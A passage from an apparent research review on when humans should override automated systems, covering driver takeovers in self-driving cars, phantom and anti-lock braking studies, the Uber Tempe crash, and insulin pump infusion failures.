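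The car's delay makes steering corrections harder to time, because tyres need a few tenths of a second to build up sideways force. A frightened driver who feels nothing happen may turn the wheel further. The car then responds more than the driver wanted, and the driver steers back even harder. The swings can grow until the tyres lose their grip or the car hits something. People who have just taken over may be especially prone to this, because they haven't recently felt how the car responds to the wheel.

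### Takeovers that the car requests

The best-known early experiment is in Gold, Damböck and colleagues' *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). They tested a system that let drivers ignore the road until it asked them to take over, roughly what SAE now calls Level 3. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees rode at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless. Then the car in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and an alarm sounded. The middle lane was free. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and the other half had seven.

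Drivers given five seconds to take over acted sooner than those given seven. On average, they started to brake after 2.1 seconds rather than 3.1, and to steer after 2.3 seconds rather than 3.7. Drivers in the seven-second group who steered therefore used about 1.4 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left only 0.6 seconds more for the manoeuvre itself. In the five-second group, three drivers either stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

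A separate group drove the same route by hand, without an alarm, and responded to the crash far more gently. Their peak acceleration, from braking and steering combined, averaged 2.9 m/s² when they had five seconds to react and 1.8 m/s² when they had seven. The drivers who had been using automation averaged 6.8 and 5.7 m/s², and 6.8 m/s² is most of the acceleration that dry tyres can provide.

Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less warning react faster but generally worse. Their evidence is thin, since they analysed only 15 drivers with five seconds' warning and 13 with seven, and the difference in acceleration between these groups could easily be due to chance. They have better evidence that drivers who had not been attending to the road reacted more violently than those who had been driving, even with seven seconds' warning.

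Only a few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so those who didn't look hit nothing, but if a motorcyclist had been in the blind spot, some of these takeovers would have ended in collisions like the one in Mountain View. Gold and colleagues interpret heavy braking as a sign that drivers had too little time, which is probably correct. But for a driver who hasn't checked the next lane, braking is usually better than changing lanes.

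Later experiments often gave drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) did so in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, in which 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h and were told to overtake a crash ahead on the left. They varied the amount of traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked and steered more sharply and came closer to a collision.

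In this experiment, drivers who resumed control within one or two seconds tended to brake and steer more smoothly than those who took longer. This doesn't contradict Gold and colleagues, because everyone had the same seven-second warning, so a quick response left five or six seconds for the manoeuvre. With a shorter warning, a driver can respond quickly and still have to rush. However, Liang and colleagues didn't control how fast people responded, so the quick ones may simply have been better drivers.

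Seven seconds was also less than most of the drivers wanted. Liang and colleagues fitted an equation to the drivers' answers and estimated that someone who needs two seconds to resume control would like about 7.9 seconds of warning. When nothing is urgent, people can take much longer. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 drivers at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request, and a car at that speed travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

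### Whether drivers' fear matches the danger

Liang and colleagues also asked drivers after each takeover how worried they had been about an accident. On average, drivers worried more in heavier traffic and with the harder memory tasks. The actual danger, measured by how close they came to a collision, also rose under these conditions.

This doesn't show that a driver who feels afraid on a particular occasion is in danger. There was a real crash ahead every time, so the experiment could not produce a false alarm. The drivers also gave their ratings afterwards, when they knew how well they had coped, whereas a driver who takes over unasked acts before knowing whether the fear is justified.

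Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which very specific explanations of a car's actions revealed its errors and made people more anxious, without making them feel safer. If anxious drivers take over more often, such explanations could cause more needless takeovers, although they might also help drivers catch real errors.

### Takeovers that nobody requests

At Level 2, the driver is already supervising and often gets no request to take over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars were fitted with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners install themselves, but in about two thirds of the recordings the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded. In 60% of the recordings, the driver took over for an ordinary manoeuvre, such as a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 of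 the others, in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that takeovers make things worse. But if a car closes at a steady speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second, whoever is driving. It starts to rise only when

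braking of the following car − braking of the car ahead > (closing speed)² / gap

For example, if the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 5 m/s, the right-hand side is 25 / 40, or about 0.6 m/s². If the car ahead is braking at 2 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at more than 2.6 m/s² before the margin starts to recover, and it takes a moment to press the pedal that hard. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. In many of these cases, the margin would probably have shrunk even without a takeover. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell from their data what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

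The recordings give some idea of why drivers take over. The researchers built a model of how drivers brake after a takeover and applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a human would. If the car in the example is closing at 5 m/s where the model predicts 4.6, they estimate that the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rise by about 20%. But adding the comparison with human braking to a model that already used the gap and closing speed barely improved its predictions.

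When a car brakes later than a person would, it may be about to brake hard enough, making a takeover needless, or it may not have detected the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou found signs of missed detection when they reviewed 749 takeovers with small safety margins or abrupt movements. The car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them, and in 97 of those the recorded signals didn't match the vehicle visible in the video. The mismatch could come from the recording, but at least some of these drivers were probably right to step in. In another 107 of the 749, a nearby vehicle was large or very close. Some of these drivers may have swerved away from trucks that were no threat.

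None of these studies measures the harm from needless takeovers. In the studies by Gold and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, drivers faced a real obstacle that the automation could not handle. Simulator studies of unrequested takeovers can have the same limitation. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, the automation fails silently and steers towards neighbouring cars, so the driver has to intervene.

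A suitable experiment would be fairly simple. A truck would drift towards the lane line and then straighten up while the automation handled the situation, and the researchers would record which drivers took over, whether they braked or swerved, and whether they hit anything. Wang and Zhou's recordings could also help, because the openpilot software is open source and researchers could in principle replay the takeovers that happened while it was driving, much as Waymo replayed its own. But these drivers chose to install an unusual system in their cars and may not react like other people.

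### When the car brakes for nothing

In phantom braking, the car slows for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver has about a second to decide whether the real danger is something the car may have detected ahead or the traffic behind.

NHTSA spent more than four years investigating this problem in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. In the typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA (2026) identified no collisions and closed the case in June without a recall, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". New reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

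A rough calculation shows why pressing the accelerator helps. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but reacts late, the gap shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. With a 20 mph drop and a 1.5-second delay, it shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a car one second behind has a gap of about 31 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision. But if the Tesla's driver assumes that the car has detected something and brakes to a stop, the same delay shrinks the gap by 47 metres and the car behind hits the Tesla.

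A driver who has used the accelerator to override ten false alarms may press it by habit the eleventh time, when a pedestrian is crossing. This would be a particularly bad out-of-context intervention, because the car would have been braking for a real obstacle. NHTSA's closing document doesn't mention any such case.

Some drivers stop using the system instead. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11471539* reproduces an unverified complaint from a Tesla owner in California who switched off cruise control after the third false braking in about 20 minutes. Switching it off avoids the problem with little downside, as long as the driver is ready to control the speed.

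NHTSA's other cases involve automatic emergency braking, which also works while a person is driving and can brake much harder than cruise control. The table combines figures from the agency's documents, Carrier Management (2024) and Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reported harm | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
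| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | None | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 47 crashes, 93 injury incidents | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 3 crashes, 3 injury incidents | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in January 2025 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | Not given | 24 crash reports, 13 injury reports, 1 report of a death | Opened in 2023 |

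NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. The agency doesn't appear to have closed the CR-V and Accord case or demanded a recall since 2024. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a December 2025 copy of the Insight and Passport file, lists the CR-V and Accord case as pending with no recall.

These reports are allegations and don't establish that false braking caused the crashes. Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. But according to NHTSA, many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. An owner who hears that false braking is normal has a reason to override the system the next time it brakes. The published summaries don't describe what the drivers did just before the crashes. Some may have made things worse by braking harder or swerving, while others may have had no time to do anything.

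In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar voluntarily recalled more than 6,000 trucks because faulty software made the radar behave as if it were further to the left than it was. The trucks could brake for vehicles in the next lane. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault, and it knew of no injuries.

False braking has to be weighed against the crashes that emergency braking prevents. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which cars with emergency braking and a collision warning had about half as many rear-end crashes. A federal standard will require emergency braking on new passenger vehicles and includes tests meant to limit false activations. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline to September 2031 (Jacob 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until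 2031*). The delay is still only a proposal, although Land Line reports it as settled. It would also give manufacturers longer before every new car has to pass the tests for false activations.

### What drivers are told

Drivers using Level 2 automation are instructed to supervise it constantly and step in whenever necessary. Owner's manuals commonly include instructions to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time. They also tend to list conditions that can cause the system to make errors, such as glare or faded lane markings. A driver can learn from this when to expect problems, but not how to tell whether the system is handling a situation correctly or whether to brake or steer.

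The clinical advice on insulin is more specific, so a user who takes a correction without first checking how much insulin the pump has delivered has clearly departed from it. Participants in the takeover experiments also had clear instructions. Gold and colleagues told theirs that they did not need to watch the road until the alarm sounded, and that they should then take the wheel.

The advice to "take over at any time" applies in every situation, so a driver can't go against it by taking over. An intervention is out of context only if it happens in a situation the advice wasn't meant for, which makes that definition hard to apply here. General driving rules are more useful. They require drivers to check that a lane is free before moving into it, and a driver who swerves into an occupied lane has clearly broken that rule, whether or not the takeover was sensible.

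Drivers can also confuse the instructions for different cars. Mukherjee and colleagues quote NHTSA guidance that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to the average driver. But waiting for the car to request a takeover is correct at Level 3 and dangerous at Level 2. A person who switches between two such cars has to unlearn a habit, as does someone who moves from Medtronic's 670G pump to the 780G, but the driver usually has no equivalent of the clinic that trains pump users.

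Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl to give drivers the legal role of "supervisor". A supervisor's liability would depend on whether the system gave adequate alerts and information about its own state and the road. If a driver took over needlessly, a court could then ask whether the driver had any way to know that the car was handling the situation.

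Manufacturers could also give more specific advice, such as to brake and stay in the lane unless the driver knows the next lane is free. Following it would probably have prevented the Mountain View collision. But it would have been bad advice for the Waymo operator near Phoenix who met a car coming the wrong way.

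## Anti-lock brakes and the habit of pumping the pedal

Long before cars could steer themselves, anti-lock brakes (ABS) meant that drivers had to unlearn the safety habit of pumping the brake pedal on slippery roads. In the 1990s, US crash figures also seemed to show that ABS was enabling panicked drivers to steer off the road. NHTSA tested this explanation on 245 drivers, so the evidence here is much better than the evidence on needless takeovers or correction doses.

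### How anti-lock brakes work

A tyre usually grips best while its wheel is still turning. If a driver brakes too hard, the wheel locks and the tyre slides. A car with locked front wheels keeps going straight even if the driver turns the steering wheel, and a car with locked rear wheels can spin.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a NHTSA report (Kahane and Dang, 2009), describes how ABS keeps wheels from locking. When the system senses that a wheel is about to lock, it releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing firmly, and can steer at the same time.

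In NHTSA's track tests between 1988 and 1991, no vehicle turned out of line in 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on. With ABS off, vehicles turned out of line in 72 of 88 stops on wet Jennite, a slippery road sealant. ABS also shortened stops by about 5% on dry concrete, 14% on ordinary wet roads and 43% on the sealant. On gravel it lengthened them by 28%, because locked wheels push up a heap of stones that helps to stop the car.

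### Why the advice on pumping reversed

Without ABS, a driver who pumps the pedal lets the wheels turn again between presses, which restores the steering for a moment. A skilled driver can do better by holding the pedal just short of locking the wheels, but few people manage that in an emergency. ABS already releases the brakes when necessary, so a driver who also lets up on the pedal only loses braking time.

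A rough calculation shows the difference. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, used a wet sealant surface where the coefficient of friction was about 0.4 at best and 0.2 for a sliding tyre. The stopping distance is

d = v² / (2 × μ × g)

where v is the speed, μ is the average friction that the brakes use, and g is 9.8 m/s². The table assumes a speed of 35 mph and a driver whose pumping applies the brakes two thirds of the time. Without ABS, it also assumes that each press gives an average friction of 0.3, because the wheels lock partway through.

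| | Average friction | Stopping distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ABS, pedal held down | 0.2 | 62 m | None |
| No ABS, pedal pumped | 0.2 | 62 m | Between presses |
| ABS, pedal held down | 0.4 | 31 m | Throughout |
| ABS, pedal pumped | 0.27 | 47 m | Throughout |

In this example, pumping without ABS doesn't lengthen the stop and gives the driver some steering, while pumping with ABS adds 16 metres with no benefit. Real systems don't always reach maximum friction, and the result depends on how the driver pumps. NHTSA said that pumping "may reduce braking capability" but didn't give a figure.

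From 1995, the agency, manufacturers and insurers ran campaigns to teach the new technique, with slogans such as "Stomp, stay, and steer". They also warned drivers that the pedal might vibrate and make a noise, and told them to keep pressing when it did.

Pumping the pedal in a car with ABS meets the first three conditions for an out-of-context intervention: the driver sees a danger, the advice was sound for older cars, and the equipment has changed. But drivers didn't necessarily know it had changed. In a 1998 telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, most people had heard of ABS, but many didn't know what it did or whether their own vehicle had it. Many pickup trucks had ABS on the rear wheels only, so a driver who stamped on the pedal could still lock the front wheels and be unable to steer.

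### The puzzle in the crash figures

As more cars with ABS reached the road, analysts expected fewer crashes. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, compared models from just before and just after they received the system. The counts of cars in fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993, which Kahane and Dang reproduce, were as follows:

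| Type of fatal crash | Last two model years without ABS | First two model years with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with another vehicle, dry road | 1,021 | 858 |
| Collision with another vehicle, wet road | 246 | 158 |
| Rollover or impact with a fixed object, any road | 431 | 463 |

ABS seemed to make little difference to the collisions in the first row, so they serve as a measure of how much people drove the two groups of cars. Relative to those collisions, wet-road collisions fell by 24%, from 0.241 to 0.184, while run-off-road crashes (last row) rose by 28%, from 0.422 to 0.540. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell by 27%. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. An insurance industry institute later found the same 28% increase in run-off-road crashes in data from 1993 to 1995.

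One explanation was that drivers steer too hard in a panic. In a car without ABS, stamping on the brake locks the front tyres, so steering has no effect and the car slides into whatever is ahead. With ABS, the driver can still steer, so the same sharp turn takes the car past the obstacle and off the road. This would account for both the fall in collisions and the rise in run-off-road crashes.

An earlier simulator study had made the idea more credible. Its simulated cars had no ABS. Mazzae and colleagues report that more than 80% of the drivers locked their wheels when another vehicle pulled out, and over 70% tried to steer with the wheels locked. If the cars had responded to the steering, some might have left the road.

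There were several rival explanations. Drivers might have pumped the pedal or let go of it when it vibrated. They might have driven faster because they trusted the brakes. ABS might have failed to stop cars on loose ground beside the road, or had faults that the track tests missed. Manufacturers might also have made some models sportier or more powerful when they added ABS.

### An experiment with a foam car

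NHTSA began a programme of nine research tasks in 1997. For the most direct test of the panic-steering explanation, Mazzae and colleagues recruited 245 drivers aged 25 to 55 in central Ohio who did not normally drive a car with ABS and had never triggered it. They assigned the drivers to cars with ABS switched on or off. On a test track, 192 drove at 45 mph on dry asphalt and 53 drove at 35 mph on wet sealant.

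The researchers told the drivers the study was about ordinary driving. The drivers followed another car around the track and, after the first lap, used a distance display meant to distract them. They passed through a mock intersection three times, with real cars waiting on either side. On the third pass, people were sitting in those cars. Before the fourth, the team replaced the cars with foam cut-outs bearing life-size photographs of a car. A cable pulled the cut-out on the right six feet into the lane when the driver was 2.5 or 3 seconds from the intersection on dry asphalt, or 2.5 seconds from it on the wet surface.

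Half of the drivers with ABS first watched a video on how to use it. Half of all the drivers on the dry course also practised braking and steering around a cone on a slippery surface.

| | Drivers | Set off ABS or locked a wheel | Hit the foam car | Left the road completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no ABS | 64 | 28% | 45% | 0 |
| Dry, ABS | 128 | 32% | 38% | 2 |
| Wet, no ABS | 17 | 94% | 100% | 0 |
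| Wet, ABS | 36 | 97% | 58% | 0 |

Nearly everyone braked and steered, and some turned the steering wheel violently, by up to 289 degrees, but only two drivers left the road. One had steered left around the foam car, and the other ran off to the right after hitting it. Mazzae and colleagues could not attribute either case to ABS or to how the driver used it. Three more cars, two of them without ABS, went over the edge of the road with one or two wheels.

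The wet surface was the better test, because nearly every driver there set off ABS or locked a wheel. ABS clearly helped drivers avoid the foam car without causing any of them to leave the road. Drivers' largest steering movements averaged 63 degrees when ABS activated and 106 degrees when the wheels locked, probably because people turn the wheel further when the car doesn't respond. If so, the panic-steering explanation exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that drivers would steer just as hard in a car that does respond.

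The researchers also checked the videos and found that none of the drivers with ABS pumped the pedal. No one seemed to take their foot off because the pedal vibrated, either. The drivers were used to ordinary brakes, but the emergency was so short that they had little time to pump. The instruction video did not significantly change how many people crashed.

### How much the experiment could rule out

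Neither the experiment nor a companion study in a driving simulator confirmed or disproved the panic-steering explanation. People in the simulator also steered excessively but seldom left the road. The two drivers who completely left the track in the experiment both had ABS, but so did two thirds of the people on the dry course, so this would happen about 44% of the time by chance. None of the 36 drivers with ABS left the road on the wet surface, but a true rate as high as 8% is compatible with that. Fatal run-off-road crashes are so rare that no experiment of this size could directly detect a 28% increase in them.

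The set-up also made it easier to stay on the road. The foam car blocked only half the lane and there was no oncoming traffic, so most people could steer left into an empty lane. Mazzae and colleagues recommended tests at higher speeds and in other situations. Outside experiments, many cars leave the road on bends, or because the driver is drowsy or drunk. The researchers had excluded anyone with a recent drink-driving conviction.

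That exclusion may matter a great deal. Kahane and Dang cite a study by Harless and Hoffer that found the early increase in run-off-road crashes almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with ABS were in 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinkers were especially bad at using ABS at first and eventually learned how it worked.

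### The long-term effect

By about 2002, most safety specialists thought that the problem had been drivers' unfamiliarity with ABS and that education and experience had largely solved it. Three follow-up studies had found no significant increase in run-off-road crashes in cars after 1995. But those studies covered only two or three years of crashes, and their estimates still suggested some increase. They also did not account for airbags, which many models received at about the same time as ABS. Airbags prevent some deaths in frontal crashes, and that benefit could have been mistaken for an effect of ABS.

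Kahane and Dang corrected for airbags and used data from 1995 to 2007. Their estimates for passenger cars were:

| Type of crash | Change in fatal crashes with ABS | Change in all crashes with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Run-off-road | +9% | +1% |
| Run-off-road on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +13% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | −4% | −17% |
| The same collisions on wet, snowy or icy roads | −12% | −37% |

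The overall change in fatal crashes is indistinguishable from zero, but ABS clearly reduced crashes in general. For pickups, vans and SUVs, fatal crashes rose by an estimated 1%, also indistinguishable from zero, and all crashes fell by an estimated 8%.

The excess in fatal run-off-road crashes had shrunk from 28% to 9%, but it was still statistically significant. Kahane and Dang wrote that they could not convincingly explain it. They thought some drivers might still not know how to use ABS. They also suggested that even drivers who don't panic may run off the road, because a tyre has limited grip and using most of it for braking leaves little for steering.

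For example, if braking uses 90% of the grip, about 44% remains for steering, because the two forces act at right angles and combine as √(0.9² + 0.44²) ≈ 1. On the wet sealant, that allows a sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s². The car from the earlier swerving example would reach this at 80 km/h with only about 9 degrees of steering. If the driver turns further, the tyres may start to slide sideways, and if the rear tyres slide first, the car spins. ABS can stop a wheel from locking but usually can't correct such a spin. Such spins would fit the especially large increase in cars that hit fixed objects side-on, although Kahane and Dang offer this explanation only as a possibility and had no direct evidence for it.

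Electronic stability control can correct such a spin. It compares the driver's steering with the car's actual movement and brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line. NHTSA estimated in 2007 that adding it to cars with ABS cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%. Together, the two systems would multiply the risk by 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70, a 30% reduction compared with a car that had neither. A later NHTSA analysis associated stability control in cars with 47% fewer fatal impacts with fixed objects. US rules required stability control on new passenger vehicles from September 2011, so the excess risk from ABS became much less important before anyone had explained it.

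### Testing an explanation that fits the crash figures

Panic steering could explain the 28% increase, but most of the rival explanations could explain it equally well. To tell them apart, researchers had to check what else each one predicted.

In the early data, Mazzae and colleagues report, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 29% on dry roads and 17% on wet ones. If panic steering were the cause, the rise should have been larger on wet roads, where hard braking nearly always sets off ABS. Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell, but they would have risen if many drivers had pumped the pedal and taken longer to stop. If drivers had become bolder, they would probably have driven faster. NHTSA measured slightly higher average speeds on public roads for cars with ABS, but the difference was not significant.

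The suspicion that manufacturers had made cars sportier when they added ABS was harder to check until some of them dropped ABS as standard equipment. Kahane and Dang found that those models, too, had more run-off-road crashes on slippery roads when they were equipped with ABS. A change that only coincided with the introduction of ABS would probably not have been reversed when ABS was dropped.

Unfamiliarity with ABS has received less scrutiny than panic steering as an explanation for the excess crashes. The early excess shrank after the education campaigns began, as this explanation predicts. But the stability of the remaining excess is harder to explain this way, since Kahane and Dang found similar increases in older and newer groups of cars. A better test would compare people who had just switched to ABS with people who had used it for years, in the same models and on the same kinds of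 road. Crash records that list only the car's equipment can't provide that comparison, because they don't show what the driver was used to or how the driver used the pedal.

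## Cases where the harm came from not intervening

Some failures cause harm unless the user intervenes, because the machine cannot recover by itself. Never intervening would therefore be unsafe, even though it would keep users from stacking insulin doses or swerving into a motorcyclist. A test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, and a pump with a blocked infusion set can leave its user without insulin while logging every dose as delivered.

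### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

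| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
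| 1.2 | Sees a bicycle fully in its path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from 45 mph mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software had more than five seconds of data on a person walking steadily across the road, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers told investigators that they often encountered people doing so.

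Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared the car would brake or swerve violently in response to false alarms. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the driver was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the car could still avoid a crash after the pause, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise, it would only slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

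The pause may have mattered less than Uber's limits on braking. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under those limits, the impact speed would have been 31 to 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the start would have reduced that speed to about 18 mph.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

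That braking system was off on the night of the crash. The NTSB found that Uber had designed the car to switch off Volvo's system whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Vasquez could have restored Volvo's braking only by driving the car herself. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) misreports this finding when it says the NTSB report suggests that the backup driver "did not configure the Uber vehicle for automatic braking".

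### What the safety driver could have done

Vasquez failed to watch the road. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

The driver told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But when officers restaged the scene four nights later, one could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

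The car came out of a bend 243 feet before the point of impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment. This estimate seems cautious. The NTSB apparently subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact, which overlooks that a car covers ground more slowly as it brakes. A car braking fully from 44 mph stops in only about 70 feet, so the driver could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds. Even braking later than that might have given Herzberg time to walk clear.

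Vasquez looked up with about one second left. The distracted drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator took 2.1 seconds to start braking after an alarm, so she had little chance of braking in time. She could have served as the backup during the software's pause only if she had been watching before it started.

The NTSB has found the same problem in ordinary partly automated cars. It included inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

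### When insulin doesn't reach the body

If an infusion set blocks or comes loose, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but the extra insulin stays in the tubing or leaks onto the skin. Some pumps sound an alarm when pressure builds in a blocked tube, but a cannula that has slipped out creates no such pressure, so the pump may give no warning.

Pumps carry only rapid-acting insulin, so the user has no long-acting dose to fall back on if delivery stops. Within hours, the body starts to break down fat for fuel, which produces ketones and can lead to fatal ketoacidosis.

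Consider again the person with a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit, whose glucose rises by about 38 mg/dL an hour without background insulin. If the set comes loose at 11 p.m. with glucose at 120, the reading reaches 300 shortly before 4 a.m. Suppose the algorithm has responded with extra doses, and the pump shows nine units on board. The dose formula gives

(300 − 120) / 20 − 9 = 0 units

The calculator does the same calculation and shows the same display as it did two hours after the 100-gram meal. The nine units were under the skin then, so the person only had to wait, but this time none of the insulin has arrived and the person needs about nine units from a pen. When insulin isn't arriving, the calculator's advice is therefore most misleading if the algorithm has ordered the most.

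Users are advised to check ketones, inject the correction dose with a pen or syringe, and replace the infusion set. Avari and colleagues tell hospitals to start another source of insulin immediately if a cannula blocks or a pump comes off. They prefer blood tests for ketones because urine tests can lag.

Clinics set slightly different thresholds, but these are typical:

| Measurement | Usual response |
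|---|---|
| Glucose above 250 mg/dL (14 mmol/L) that isn't falling one to two hours after a correction | Test ketones and inspect the set |
| Ketones below 0.6 mmol/L | Normal, but test again if glucose stays high |
| Ketones of 0.6 to 1.5 mmol/L | Inject insulin if the set is suspect, replace the set, and test again within two hours |
| Ketones of 1.5 to 3 mmol/L | Do the same and call the diabetes team promptly |
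| Ketones of 3 mmol/L or more, or repeated vomiting with raised ketones | Get emergency care |

The right response to a failed infusion set is to inject insulin with a pen and replace the set, but the pump has no record of the injection. Once the new set is working, the algorithm may add its own doses to the injected insulin, which could cause low blood sugar. The user may therefore have to keep the pump in manual mode for a few hours.

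### Ketoacidosis among users of automated pumps

Studies differ on whether automated pumps make ketoacidosis more likely. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis, found eight cases among 519 young people in six trials. Seven of the cases were in the groups with automated pumps. The meta-analysis reports a rate 2.24 times as high with automation (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42).

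That interval is surprisingly narrow, because estimating a ratio so precisely would normally take around 30 cases. If twice as many participants had automated pumps as not, which is a common design, at least seven of eight cases would fall in the automated groups about 20% of the time by chance alone. *Severe Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children with Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, cites another meta-analysis of trials that found no significant difference, and an observational study of 3,157 Control-IQ users that found lower rates. The observational result isn't conclusive either, because people who choose an automated pump may differ from those who don't.

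Hospital records show that failed insulin delivery causes some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, though it is not the main cause. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* covers 306 admissions to a Norwegian university hospital over ten years. Pump failure caused 24 of them, while forgotten or deliberately omitted insulin caused 91. Only six admissions involved automated pumps, and pump failure caused three of them. These counts can't show which kind of pump is safer without the number of people in the area who used each kind.

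Cases that stop short of ketoacidosis are much more common. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* followed Omnipod 5 users and recorded one case of ketoacidosis, which developed from a viral infection. It also recorded 52 episodes with glucose of at least 300 mg/dL and ketones above 1.0 mmol/L, about one for every two years of use. The researchers judged 20 of these related to the device and 23 possibly related. Parents probably stopped some from getting worse by injecting insulin or changing the pod, but others may have ended without help.

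The same study included one case of severe low blood sugar, in a child who vomited after a user-ordered insulin dose without a meal. Advice that only discouraged manual doses might have prevented that case, but it would not have helped with the 52 episodes of high ketones.

### Telling a failed set from insulin that is still acting

No single observation reliably separates the two, but several together usually can.

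| Observation | Insulin is probably acting | Insulin may not be arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Recent events | A large meal in the last few hours | No meal to explain the rise, or a new set just before it began |
| Glucose trend | Levelling off or falling | Still rising although the pump keeps adding insulin |
| Earlier correction | Glucose starts to fall within one to two hours | No response after two hours |
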